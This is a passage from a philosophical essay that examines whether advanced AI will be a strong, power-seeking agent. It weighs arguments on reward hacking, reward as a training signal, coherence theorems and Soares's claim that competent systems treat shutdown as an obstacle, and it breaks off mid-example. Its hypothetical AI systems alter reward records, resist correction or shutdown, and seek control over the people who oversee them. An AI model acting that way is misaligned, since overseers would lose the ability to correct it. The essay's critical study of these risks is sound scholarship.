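The charge concerns the word "misaligned", which Dung applies to any system that does not try to do what its designers want. Taken literally, this includes a system that never tries to do anything. A vast question-answering machine that gives excellent scientific advice but pursues nothing would count as misaligned, even if its designers were delighted with it. It may even be "capable" of disempowering humanity in Dung's sense, because that depends only on what would happen if it tried.

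On this literal reading, Dung's third premise, that someone will build a misaligned version of such AI, is easy to accept, because the answering machine would make it true. But his fourth premise, that some misaligned system will try to disempower humanity, becomes much harder to accept, because a system that doesn't try to do anything doesn't try to seize power, however useful power would be.

Dung clearly has something narrower in mind. When he explains the third premise, he says that some capable systems will pursue goals that differ from the ones their designers want them to have. This excludes the answering machine and makes the fourth premise more plausible. But the third premise then includes the claim that some systems will have goals of their own, which Dung's main reasons don't establish. He argues that human wishes are hard to specify, that a system may not keep to its intended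 goal in unfamiliar situations, and that many builders would all have to succeed. These are good reasons to think that if powerful AI systems have goals, some of those goals will be wrong. They are much weaker reasons to think that the systems will have goals stable and wide enough to make power worth seeking.

The verb "try" can shift in the same way. We might say that the answering machine weakly "tries" to give good answers, because assuming so helps us predict it. But then the sense of "trying to disempower humanity" should also be weak, and mean behaviour that tends towards disempowerment in many circumstances. A machine acquires that tendency only if it notices that disempowering humanity would be useful and acts accordingly, as the powerful optimiser in Dung's defence of the fourth premise does.

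The effect on a reader's estimate can be large. Suppose a reader gives the third premise a probability of 95%, because almost anything counts as misaligned, and the fourth 80%, because she is imagining a powerful optimiser. Multiplied together, they give 76%. But suppose she also thinks there is only a 50% chance that any of the misaligned systems will be a powerful optimiser, and that no other kind would try to disempower humanity. She should then give the fourth premise 40%, which lowers the combined figure to 38%. The numbers are invented, but she could halve her estimate this way without changing her mind about how powerful optimisers behave.

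It counts in Dung's favour that his argument needs only one dangerous system. Grace's basic case includes the claim that *any given* superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, while Dung can allow that nearly all of them are harmless tools. He expects many states and companies to be able to build such systems, and assuming that one of the systems will be a strong agent is a weaker assumption than that most will be. That agent would still have to be misaligned and capable of disempowering humanity.

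Second, Dung gives some reason to expect AI systems to be strict optimisers, rather than just assuming it. He considers the objection that human motivation is a mixture of competing drives, with no clear boundary between final and instrumental goals, and concedes that if AI minds are like that, we cannot cleanly infer that they will seek power on a massive scale. He replies that standard reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and he takes this reward to determine the model's final goal, though he admits to significant uncertainty. This is an argument for strong agency, or at least for unity, and if it succeeds, the fourth premise has the support it needs. The charge of equivocation is therefore too harsh if it means that Dung never notices the gap. A fairer charge is that his argument depends on a claim about what training produces, which is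 missing from his list of premises.

### A difference in degree

In a note, Dung considers the objection that AI could disempower humanity only if it had agency, and that current systems are not agents. He replies that current systems differ from full agents in degree, not in kind. His evidence is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, like the boat that kept hitting the same green blocks. Current systems already do this, and in a sufficiently powerful system such behaviour could plausibly lead to disempowerment. He concludes that enough agency might emerge as other abilities improve, particularly long-term planning and reasoning, and adds that people have incentives to build agents on purpose.

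The reply that agency comes in degrees answers anyone who thinks machines can never become agents because agency requires some special ingredient. It doesn't answer Grace, who also thinks agency comes in degrees. Even if no exact point separates weak agency from strong, some degrees of agency may be too small to produce power-seeking. Anyone whose argument requires more agency than that has to show that AI systems will have it.

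Reward hacking might show this if more power were enough to turn an ordinary case into an attempt at disempowerment, but that depends on what the system wants. Suppose the revenue system learns to alter the figure on the sales dashboard. If it wants a high figure tonight, a more powerful version will alter the dashboard faster or hide the change better, and then it will have what it wants. If it wants the figure to stay high for as long as possible, it has a reason to prevent anyone from correcting the dashboard, so control over the people who could correct it becomes useful. Both systems hack their reward and may be equally powerful, but they have different time horizons.

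Dung's suggestion that agency may grow along with planning and reasoning has a similar weakness. Better planning can extend a system's horizon and flexibility by letting it look further ahead and find more ways to reach its goal, but it doesn't obviously make the goal itself wider or more lasting. A system could plan a single delivery very well and then stop. There may be reasons why the components of agency tend to grow together, but the fact that each comes in degrees is not one of them.

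Dung writes that enough agency *might* emerge, which is hard to deny. This claim supports a probabilistic version of his argument, since even a moderate chance of strong agency adds to the risk. But his stated conclusion is that humanity *will* be permanently disempowered by 2100, and that would require much stronger support.

### The earlier dispute about intelligence

In 2021, Müller and Cannon made a similarly structured charge about the word "intelligence", which received a detailed reply. The orthogonality thesis says that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon held that this is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching given goals, while the premise about superintelligent AI escaping human control concerns general intelligence. Although general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the thesis would still be true only of the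 instrumental part, and the remaining part might lead the system to change its goals.

They then apply each meaning in turn to both premises. If both concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. A person raised to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a far more intelligent being presumably could too.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the system would be dangerous. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to step outside this "frame" and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They can see no principled reason why a machine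 that can widen its frame like the general should stop before it asks whether its goal is worth pursuing. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can supposedly think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Since it hasn't yet changed its goal, it would compare the two options by the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the machine can reflect on its goal and still keep it.

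The machine would switch goals in unusual cases. Suppose a more powerful AI system threatened to destroy the machine and all the paperclips it could find, but promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine would agree because that would leave more paperclips in existence.

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the claim that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go program. The claim could mean that the program can't consider a proposition, or that it can't come to accept it. A superintelligent program could certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means the number of games it wins, the proposition is false, and an intelligent system should reject it. If "utility" means the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program could accept the proposition without changing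 its plans, because pleasure and suffering have no bearing on its goal.

He concedes that his reply would mostly fail if three contested claims were all true: that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn what it is, and that an agent who knew it would have to act on it. He doubts that all three are true, and argues that the possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe but doesn't remove it. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

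Häggström's reply to the charge about intelligence is good. An ability to reflect does not commit a system to any particular standard, and a machine could use that ability entirely to make paperclips. But he gets this result by assuming a machine with a great deal of unity and persistence, which judges everything by one fixed final goal, including proposals to change that goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine built to maximise paperclips couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and adopt a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. That is true if we define a final goal as one an agent would never abandon for a worthier one, but the definition doesn't establish whether the machines we build will have such goals. Häggström acknowledges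 some circularity, because the possibility of stable final goals is part of the theory he is defending. He raises the problem only in connection with objective morality, but it also arises from Grace's objection, because a pseudo-agent might drift from one goal to another without any moral insight.

Defending the argument against the charge about "intelligence" therefore makes it depend more heavily on strong agency. Answering the charge about agency can also make the charge about "intelligence" harder to answer. Grace says that a weak agent may not be agentic enough to seek power. Müller and Cannon say that a generally intelligent machine may be able to revise its goals, which could prevent it from pursuing a destructive one. If a defender answers Grace by describing a system that understands more of the world and thinks more flexibly, Müller and Cannon can ask why that system would keep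 a destructive goal.

A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, makes a related accusation. It accepts as reasonable the claim that a highly intelligent machine could in theory have hostile or alien goals, but objects when people use this possibility to support higher estimates of the chance that AI will actually be hostile. The same caution applies to agency. Häggström's paperclip machine is good evidence that a strong agent with a terrible goal is possible, but it gives us almost no information about how likely anyone is to build one.

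### The charge since 2022

More recent work still presses parts of Grace's objection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the assumption of unity, arguing that scenarios based on instrumental convergence treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines all its instrumental goals. It proposes instead that an agent has a conglomerate of values, which direct its attention to steps that have seemed effective in the past. The agent therefore never considers most of the astronomical number of routes that might in theory lead to a goal. On this account, an AI system that pursued only one goal, such as making paperclips, would remain confined to a very small niche.

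If this is right, the systems that most resemble utility maximisers will not be the general and powerful ones, which weakens versions of the argument that require a completely unified agent. However, an agent with many values can still seek power. An employee who wants both a promotion and free evenings can still spend years working her way onto the board. Having several goals might restrain an AI system if some of them conflicted with taking control, but it might also give the system several uses for the same resources. The objection therefore counts more against the idea of a utility maximiser than against the broader idea of strong agency, which doesn't require one goal to override all the others.

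Thorstad finds a similar gap in the instrumental convergence thesis, between the claim that power is useful and the claim that AI systems will seek it to a catastrophic degree. He calls the second claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and concludes that the arguments for it face significant obstacles. His objection would apply even if every advanced AI system were a strong agent, because a strong agent can understand that power is useful and still have sufficient reason not to pursue it that far.

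## Do the reasons for expecting AI agents support strong agency?

Thorstad's objection does not depend on how many strong agents there will be. The case for expecting any rests on the three usual reasons for expecting goal-directed AI: buyers would value it, training might produce it, and inconsistency harms a system enough to give it reason to become consistent. A reason can support one component of strong agency without supporting another. For example, a firm that wants an agent to work unsupervised for two months has reason to pay for a longer horizon, but not for a goal that concerns the whole world.

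### What buyers would pay for

Suppose a retailer wants to open a shop in Leeds. A system that only answers questions could do most of the thinking, but an employee would have to break the project down, ask about sites, rents and builders, and decide what to ask next. An agent could be given the goal and work out the rest. In a post for AI Impacts, Grace argues that people would pay for goal-directedness because it automates the high-level strategy as well as the details.

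The saving grows with the length of the job. If opening the shop takes sixty decisions over three months, a buyer who delegates only single decisions has to keep somebody on hand for all sixty. The agent must also cope when a landlord withdraws or a permit arrives late, or the employee will have to keep stepping in. Commercial demand is therefore a good reason to expect agents to have long horizons and flexibility, and the tasks that AI agents can complete have been getting longer.

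The retailer wants the agent to persist when a landlord says no. But if she decides on York instead of Leeds, she wants it to drop Leeds at once, and when the shop opens she wants it to stop. So she has reason to pay for an agent that persists despite obstacles, but one that also persisted against her instructions would be a worse product.

Grace argues that buyers also have reasons to avoid the most strongly agentic systems. If a utility maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would do terrible things, buyers should run into smaller versions of the problem long before anything terrible happens. For example, an agent told to open a shop as cheaply as possible might hire builders who ignore fire regulations. Grace therefore expects the most profitable systems to stop well short of utility maximisation, at a level of agency that gives users much of what they want without side effects that cancel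 the benefit. As minor evidence, she observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways. She thinks the most profitable level will probably still be more agency than is good for society, because some side effects will harm other people.

I find this fairly persuasive about typical products.

This argument assumes that buyers can see the defect before they rely on the product, but Carlsmith's third step concerns systems that look attractive enough to deploy and later turn out to seek power. It also provides little evidence about unusual buyers. A hedge fund or an army may want plans that nobody could have foreseen, and Dung's argument requires only one dangerous system.

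In 2022, Grace imagined a future in which people mostly wanted systems like the GPT and DALL-E of that time, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies now also sell coding agents, so that picture is partly out of date. Her point about scope has held up better, because a company that buys a coding agent still wants it to fix the code and leave everything else alone.

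### AI workers and company-sized goals

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) expect AI systems to have wider goals than this. They examine four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers or a ban on AI research might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might not lead them to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable the ones whose goals would.

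Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI agents will have harmless goals. They note that the major AI laboratories want to supply companies with AI workers, and argue that an effective worker needs the goal of promoting its company's success. Companies often compete in ways that let one gain only if another loses. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that developers will build systems that reliably pursue long-term goals for the benefit of some people over others, and that these systems will come into significant conflict with humans.

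If they are right, commercial demand supports wide scope and lasting persistence as well as horizon and flexibility. But a company can succeed without every worker aiming for its success. A warehouse worker may be excellent at her job while caring only about getting today's orders out. Employers write job descriptions, budgets and approval limits partly so that staff don't have to judge what is best for the whole firm, and they could do the same for AI workers. The argument is stronger for senior jobs. An AI system that replaced a chief executive would have to weigh one part of the business against another over many years, and a firm might feel forced to appoint one if its competitors had done so.

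In *Defending Alignment*, published in the same journal, Rory Svarc challenges a later step in the argument by comparing AI systems to nation-states. States plan for the long term by building sovereign wealth funds and maintaining armies in peacetime, put some people's welfare above others', and come into serious conflict. These facts alone don't seriously challenge the view that states won't destroy humanity. For a serious challenge, we would want a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with an account of the psychology of the people who control them. Svarc finds no such mechanism in the argument about AI workers.

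Svarc makes a similar point about market pressure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine very intelligent AI systems that are indifferent to humanity and leave the Earth. They argue that indifferent AI would not remain the only kind, because the laboratories would resume work until they had systems they could use. Svarc answers that if economic incentives discourage building systems that ignore us, we should expect much stronger incentives to build systems with no desire to destroy us.

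In their published response, Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with the comparison to states but point out that states deter one another because each can do the other serious damage, whereas humans may be unable to deter systems vastly more powerful than themselves. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering thousands of years, over which states pose a serious risk of catastrophe too. They add that AI systems may live in a hostile environment, in which people constantly replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals, and that this would make power-seeking more likely to end in catastrophe. They meant their challenges to show only that a good outcome is less likely, not that a bad one will happen.

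Neither side says much about whether AI workers would have company-wide goals, but the response depends on it. A stock-ordering system with no goals beyond tonight doesn't need to be deterred, however powerful it is. Similarly, replacing a system frustrates its goals only if at least one of them outlasts its current task.

### What reward does to a system

Dung's reason for expecting strict optimisers comes from reinforcement learning. A system acts, receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. Rewards can arrive at different times, so engineers commonly train the system to achieve a high discounted sum:

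*G* = *r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward after *t* steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. The designers specify the reward, and anything else affects the sum only by leading to reward. Dung therefore takes the reward function to fix the system's final goal and to separate that goal from anything the system seeks as a means.

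If this is right, training gives a system unity but doesn't necessarily make it look far ahead. Suppose each step is a day and the revenue system can earn a reward of 100 thirty days from now. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that reward adds about 74 to the sum. With γ = 0.9, it adds about 4, so a reward of 5 today would count for more. Scope also depends on the designers' choices, because a reward for one shop's sales covers only that shop.

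Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes the inference that a system trained with reward will have reward as its goal. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argues that reward is a signal that reinforces the computations that led to it. Training can work this way without the system representing the reward, let alone wanting it.

Three revenue systems, each trained with the day's takings as reward, could set the same prices during training for different reasons. The first wants high reward and sets good prices to get it. The second wants revenue and doesn't care what number the training algorithm records. The third has only habits, such as discounting on quiet Mondays and charging more for umbrellas when it rains. All three would receive the same reward, so the engineers could not tell from the reward alone which one they had built. The difference might appear only when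 a system gets a chance to alter the reward record. The first would take it, while the other two would have no reason to.

Training can miss its intended result even when the feedback is correct, as an example that Svarc discusses shows. A model learned to evaluate algebraic expressions and to ask for the value of any unknown variable. It responded properly when there were one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked a redundant question before answering. Its developers described it as behaving as though it had the goal of asking at least one question. We could equally call this a habit, and nothing in the behaviour suggests a goal beyond the exercise.

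Training could still produce planners, despite Turner's objection. On long and varied tasks, a system will eventually meet situations that its habits don't cover, so one that represents outcomes and works out how to reach them should earn more reward. Such training is a good reason to expect flexibility and a planning horizon about as long as the training tasks. It is a weaker reason to expect persistence, because if every task starts afresh, the system earns nothing by carrying a goal from one task to the next.

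Defenders of the disempowerment argument can also accept that a system's goal can differ from what it was rewarded for in training. Carlsmith's maze system, which learned to look for green arrows, is an example. But they then can't use Dung's reason for expecting a *single* final goal, because training might leave a system with several goals that guide it in different circumstances.

### Messy minds

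Dung himself considers this possibility when he discusses the objection that AI minds might be as messy as human ones. A woman who saves for retirement may find thirty years later that she hates spending the money, so that a means has become something like an end. Any of her other drives might keep her from seeking power. Dung gives the example that some people don't like being the centre of attention.

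One of his three replies is that messiness would make an AI system's goals almost impossible to predict, and only a small fraction of all logically possible goals involve human wellbeing. However, training doesn't pick goals at random from that whole set. A goal can also be harmless without involving human wellbeing, if it is small enough. And if we can't predict a messy mind's goals, we can't confidently predict that it will try to disempower humanity.

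Dung also suggests that an AI system's tendency to seek power might override its other dispositions. Humans seek power, although other motives restrain them, and he thinks some would try to disempower the rest if they could. The possibility is real, and a restraint that works in a person with few opportunities might fail in an AI system with many. But this argument supports expecting some risk, not expecting AI systems to be strict optimisers.

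Dung's remaining reply is the argument from reinforcement learning. Turner disputes it, so it can't settle the matter without further evidence about what training produces. Dung also grants that a system might acquire tendencies that constrain its power-seeking.

### Money pumps

The argument from coherence starts with the fact that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £10 whenever it can switch to a supplier it prefers. If it starts with a contract with C, it will pay £10 to switch to B, £10 to switch to A, and £10 to switch back to C. It then has its original contract and £30 less. A broker could profit by repeating this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

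We can't describe these preferences by giving each supplier a score, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. An agent that always chose the supplier with the higher score would never switch between suppliers in a loop.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that extends this idea to gambles. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. One condition, transitivity, rules out the loop above. Another, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Some people infer that a highly capable system will come to behave like a utility maximiser, because it would notice that it was losing money for nothing.

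Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objects that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. The proof is short. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and let π(*h*) be the action that the system takes after *h*. Now define a utility function as follows:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

The system takes the action π(*h*) at every step, so its total utility over *T* steps is *T*. Any alternative that departs from π even once gets 0 at that step and at most 1 at every other step, so its total is at most *T* − 1. The system therefore maximises *U*. We assumed nothing about π, so the proof applies to both a chess engine and a robot that twitches on the floor.

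The twitching robot is a utility maximiser in this sense, but it has no use for money or computing power, because its twitches already give it maximum utility. Shah concludes that coherence doesn't entail goal-directedness. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that any history of behaviour can be coherent, since a utility function could rank that history above all others.

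Even the purchasing agent may be acting rationally, if it happens to like dealing with C, B, A and C in that order. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted a trip to Paris.

The proof fails if utility depends only on outcomes, such as the final bank balance, because going round the loop is then clearly a mistake. But this assumes that the system cares about outcomes, which is a large part of what the coherence argument was supposed to show. Training that grades systems by their results may make the assumption true, but then the reason to expect goal-directedness is the training rather than the coherence argument. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and denies only that the theorem shows this.

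### A force towards coherence

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace tries to identify this connection in her 2021 essay.

She points out that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any behaviour out. She also distinguishes behaviour that an observer can describe as coherent from a system that is internally coherent. For example, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will let the other choose. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off.

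Grace's example of an AI system in this position is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades it to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than she had at $5. If the assistant in fact wants her to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two, even though we could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence of deals.

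Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. A system might reform its own preferences, the people or processes that create it might make it more coherent, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. In each case she expects the result to resemble the starting point with less internal conflict. A creature that gives between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one may settle on exactly twelve, but it is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin. She also expects a more coherent system to waste less effort, and compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates between three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles just before the next cuts everything outside the core business. Because a more coherent agent pushes harder towards whatever it wants, she concludes that coherence favours goal-directedness and, at least weakly, risk.

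Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force towards coherence is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, as the Allais paradox shows. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. No utility function over these sums fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.11 × *u*(£1m) is greater than 0.10 × *u*(£5m) + 0.01 × *u*(£0), and the second implies the reverse. People often keep to both choices even after someone explains the conflict. Grace adds that a creature with nothing like preferences might feel no direct pressure to become coherent, although its makers could still have reason to reform it.

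Her 2022 post also questions whether repairing inconsistent preferences would help. In its example, an entity prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The entity notices that it prefers oranges to pears directly, but that its other preferences imply the reverse, since it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, which it values the same as oranges. It corrects this by valuing oranges and pears equally, but its preferences are still circular.

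To check this result, suppose an entity pays £1 each time it switches to a fruit it prefers. Before the repair, it starts with an apple, pays to switch to a pear, pays to switch to an orange, swaps the orange for a banana for free, and pays to get an apple back, losing £3 in total. After the repair, the switch from pear to orange is free, but the entity now prefers bananas to oranges, so it pays for that switch instead and still loses £3 every round. Grace guesses that repairs like this are rarer than ones that help, but she doesn't know.

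Shah agrees that Grace's argument explains how a system might go from weakly having goals to strongly having them, but he finds the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals, less convincing. He also thinks it is more useful to ask whether a system considers many plans, predicts their consequences, scores them on some simple measure and carries out the best. A route planner, for example, finds good plans but doesn't carry them out. Ranking routes more consistently would have little to do with whether it might take over the world.

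### Gaps in preferences

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies that leave them worse off by their own preferences, such as strategies that lose them money. He mainly disputes completeness, the assumption that an agent choosing between any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent may do neither, in which case it has a *gap* in its preferences.

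Suppose a purchasing agent has no preference between a van and a forklift truck. If it were indifferent, filling the van's tank would make it prefer the van. If it has a gap, it may still have no preference once the tank is full. The gap therefore seems to expose the agent to another money pump. The agent could trade the van with a full tank for the forklift, then trade the forklift for the same van with an empty tank. It had no preference against either trade, but it ends up with something worse than it started with.

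Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Since it turned down the van with the full tank, it will refuse the van with the empty tank and keep the forklift. It avoids the loss without ranking vans and forklifts on a single scale.

Adam Bales reaches a related conclusion in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He rejects the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. There is also a practical reason to doubt the argument, since an agent loses money to a money pump only if someone offers it the right series of trades. A system that is never offered such trades may have little reason to remove every inconsistency in its preferences.

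Coherence therefore gives some reason to expect unity, provided that a system already has preferences whose conflicts cause noticeable losses. It gives no reason to expect a long horizon or broad scope, since a system whose only goal is to maximize tonight's revenue can be perfectly coherent. Its effect on persistence is mixed, because a system with conflicting preferences has to change some of them to become coherent.

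### Combining the reasons

These reasons can be partly combined, because the same system could be subject to all these pressures at once. Customer demand could favor long horizons and flexibility, while pressure toward coherence could favor unity. But making a system more coherent doesn't give it a larger goal. A coding agent whose goal is to get its tests to pass by tonight would waste less effort if it became more coherent, but its goal would stay the same. Of the arguments above, only the one about AI workers gives a direct reason to expect goals of wide scope, and it is strongest for systems that run whole companies.

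| Reason | Horizon | Scope | Unity | Persistence | Flexibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic incentives | Strong: delegation saves most on long tasks | Weak for most jobs, stronger for AI managers | Weak: buyers also want rules and limits | Medium: until the task ends or the owner changes her mind | Strong: an agent that gets stuck needs rescuing |
| Training | Medium: it depends on the length of tasks and the discounting of rewards | Weak: it depends on what the reward covers | Disputed: strong if reward becomes the final goal | Weak if each task starts afresh | Strong if the tasks are varied |
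| Coherence | None | None | Medium, if the system has costly conflicts between preferences | Mixed: reform changes preferences before it settles them | Weak: it reduces waste but supplies no new means |

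## Is weak agency enough for power-seeking when optimisation is strong?

Some defenders of the disempowerment argument think that flexibility and planning are enough to make AI systems potentially dangerous, even without goals of wide scope. They argue that a system good enough at getting results despite obstacles will eventually treat people as obstacles too, even if its goal is modest and it has nothing like human desires. If they are right, defenders can use "agent" in its weak sense throughout the argument, and the charge of equivocation fails.

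### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, set out this view in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He says an AI system "wants" an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, and he makes no claim about the system's feelings or inner workings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about a blender's goals if it spat out its oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

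This is weak agency with the emphasis on obstacles, and like weak agency it comes in degrees.

Soares then claims that wanting things and being good at long tasks are more or less the same fact. AI systems in 2023 were poor at large engineering projects and showed little sign of wanting anything. He thinks the two had to go together, because large projects run into unforeseen trouble, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a test failing for no obvious reason. To finish, a system must keep returning to the same target after each setback instead of switching to a new one.

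Soares has argued elsewhere that a system couldn't avoid this by writing the whole plan in advance and leaving people to carry it out, because something has to keep reasoning as the results come in. A biologist's next experiment depends on the result of the last one, and a plan that covered every possible result would be impossibly long. Even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game starts.

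One reader who reviewed Soares's post restated the point by comparing how investors and people worried about safety react to the fact that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals by itself. Investors complain that this keeps AI from running a company as well as Jeff Bezos, while people worried about safety are relieved. Any progress on the investors' problem therefore gives people worried about safety less reason to be relieved.

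Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, they write that building AI that can do impressive enough things will tend to make it want things, again in a purely behavioural sense. This also explains Soares's short answer to Grace's objections, that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but won't matter. He can accept that her house-tidying machine is harmless, because his claim is about systems that can do things nobody has written rules for, which he expects to shape the future.

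There is a little evidence that adaptability is linked to performance on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) tested AI agents on simple exercises measuring persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and compared the results with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on one adaptability exercise had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. However, the results are preliminary, and the correlation may partly reflect that better models tend to do better at most things. The exercises also measure whether an agent keeps going within a task, which is little evidence of whether it would keep pursuing the task if its user cancelled it.

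Soares also draws on human evolution, which produced creatures that keep finding new ways to eat well and impress their friends. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that we expect a powerful AI system to be a unified agent that preserves itself because every intelligence we have met so far came from biological evolution. Developers also select AI systems, but for different traits. Training doesn't penalise a coding agent for letting its user close the window, whereas animals that didn't protect themselves left few descendants. Drexler's point weakens the analogy with humans, but it doesn't affect Soares's main argument about unforeseen obstacles.

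### From obstacles to people

So far, the argument has not mentioned power over humans. The full route from obstacles to people has six steps:

1. Difficult tasks in the real world involve obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system that reliably completes such tasks must notice obstacles, get past them and return to the same target.
3. A system that does this wants its target in the behavioural sense.
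4. The target may not be the one that its developers trained it to pursue or asked it to pursue.
5. Skill at getting past obstacles is general, so it also works on new kinds of obstacle.
6. People who try to shut the system down stand between it and its target, so it will try to get past them as well.

Soares compares obstacles to wrenches thrown into the works, and tells anyone who reaches for the off switch that "you're just another wrench".

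Soares supports the fourth step with the example of birth control. An alien watching early humans might have concluded that they wanted as many descendants as possible. When humans invented contraception, it became clear they had wanted other things, such as warmth and admiration, which had previously gone together with having descendants. He expects AI systems to end up with a similarly messy set of goals, though he admits that he offers even less argument for this than for his first claim.

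The move from the fifth step to the sixth is harder to accept. Whether a person counts as an obstacle depends on the target. The agent opening a shop in Leeds can learn to work around a reluctant landlord and still obey the owner when she decides to open the shop in York instead. Her message changes the target, so an agent that is very good at reaching targets will now work hard to open the shop in York.

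Soares could answer that the agent may only have seemed to obey. If its real target is something that correlated with obedience during training, the owner's message might be an obstacle to that target. This is possible, but the argument then depends on which target the system has and how firmly it holds on to it, and neither follows from skill at overcoming obstacles.

The post's reviewer, who agrees with much of it, mentions other ways to avoid the problem. A system might want to finish its task but care enough about acting with integrity to put that first when the two conflict. Developers might manage to build a system whose wants don't make betrayal attractive in unfamiliar situations. People could also refuse to build systems that pursue long tasks alone, and keep a human involved in each decision. The reviewer sees plenty of problems with all of these options but complains that the post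 discusses none of them.

The last suggestion faces commercial pressure, and the post *Tools want to become agents* describes a second difficulty. It imagines an AI tool that only produces plans. A good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, and one of those resources is the AI itself. If a retailer asked how to open a shop in Leeds, the tool might therefore recommend that she let it deal with the builders. She would still have to agree, but many companies already let AI systems edit their software.

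Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss whether developers could make AI passive, like a screwdriver that stops turning screws when you put it down. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they answer that passivity conflicts with usefulness. They also point out that many people who seem lazy start grabbing resources as soon as they play a board game, and that most lazy people have never had an easy way to win a billion dollars or create servants cleverer than themselves. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* adds that a system with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied overall. For example, a system that has finished tonight's stock list but has a slight preference for being more certain that the list is correct still has a reason to act, and more computing power might help.

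This is a good reason not to rely on a system having one modest goal, since it may have others. The board game is less helpful to their case. A player who tries to own every railway on the board may compete hard and find clever new tactics, but she doesn't try to buy a real railway, and she stops wanting them when the game ends.

### Stop or continue

Soares's argument is informal, and he describes it as vague. Other researchers have tried to prove that many different goals give a system reason to avoid being shut down. A small example shows how the proofs work.

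A system can either stop now or continue to a junction and go from there to one of three other end states. Stopping is also an end state, and the system stays permanently in whichever of the four it reaches. The value of each end state to the system is drawn independently at random from the numbers between 0 and 100. The junction has no value.

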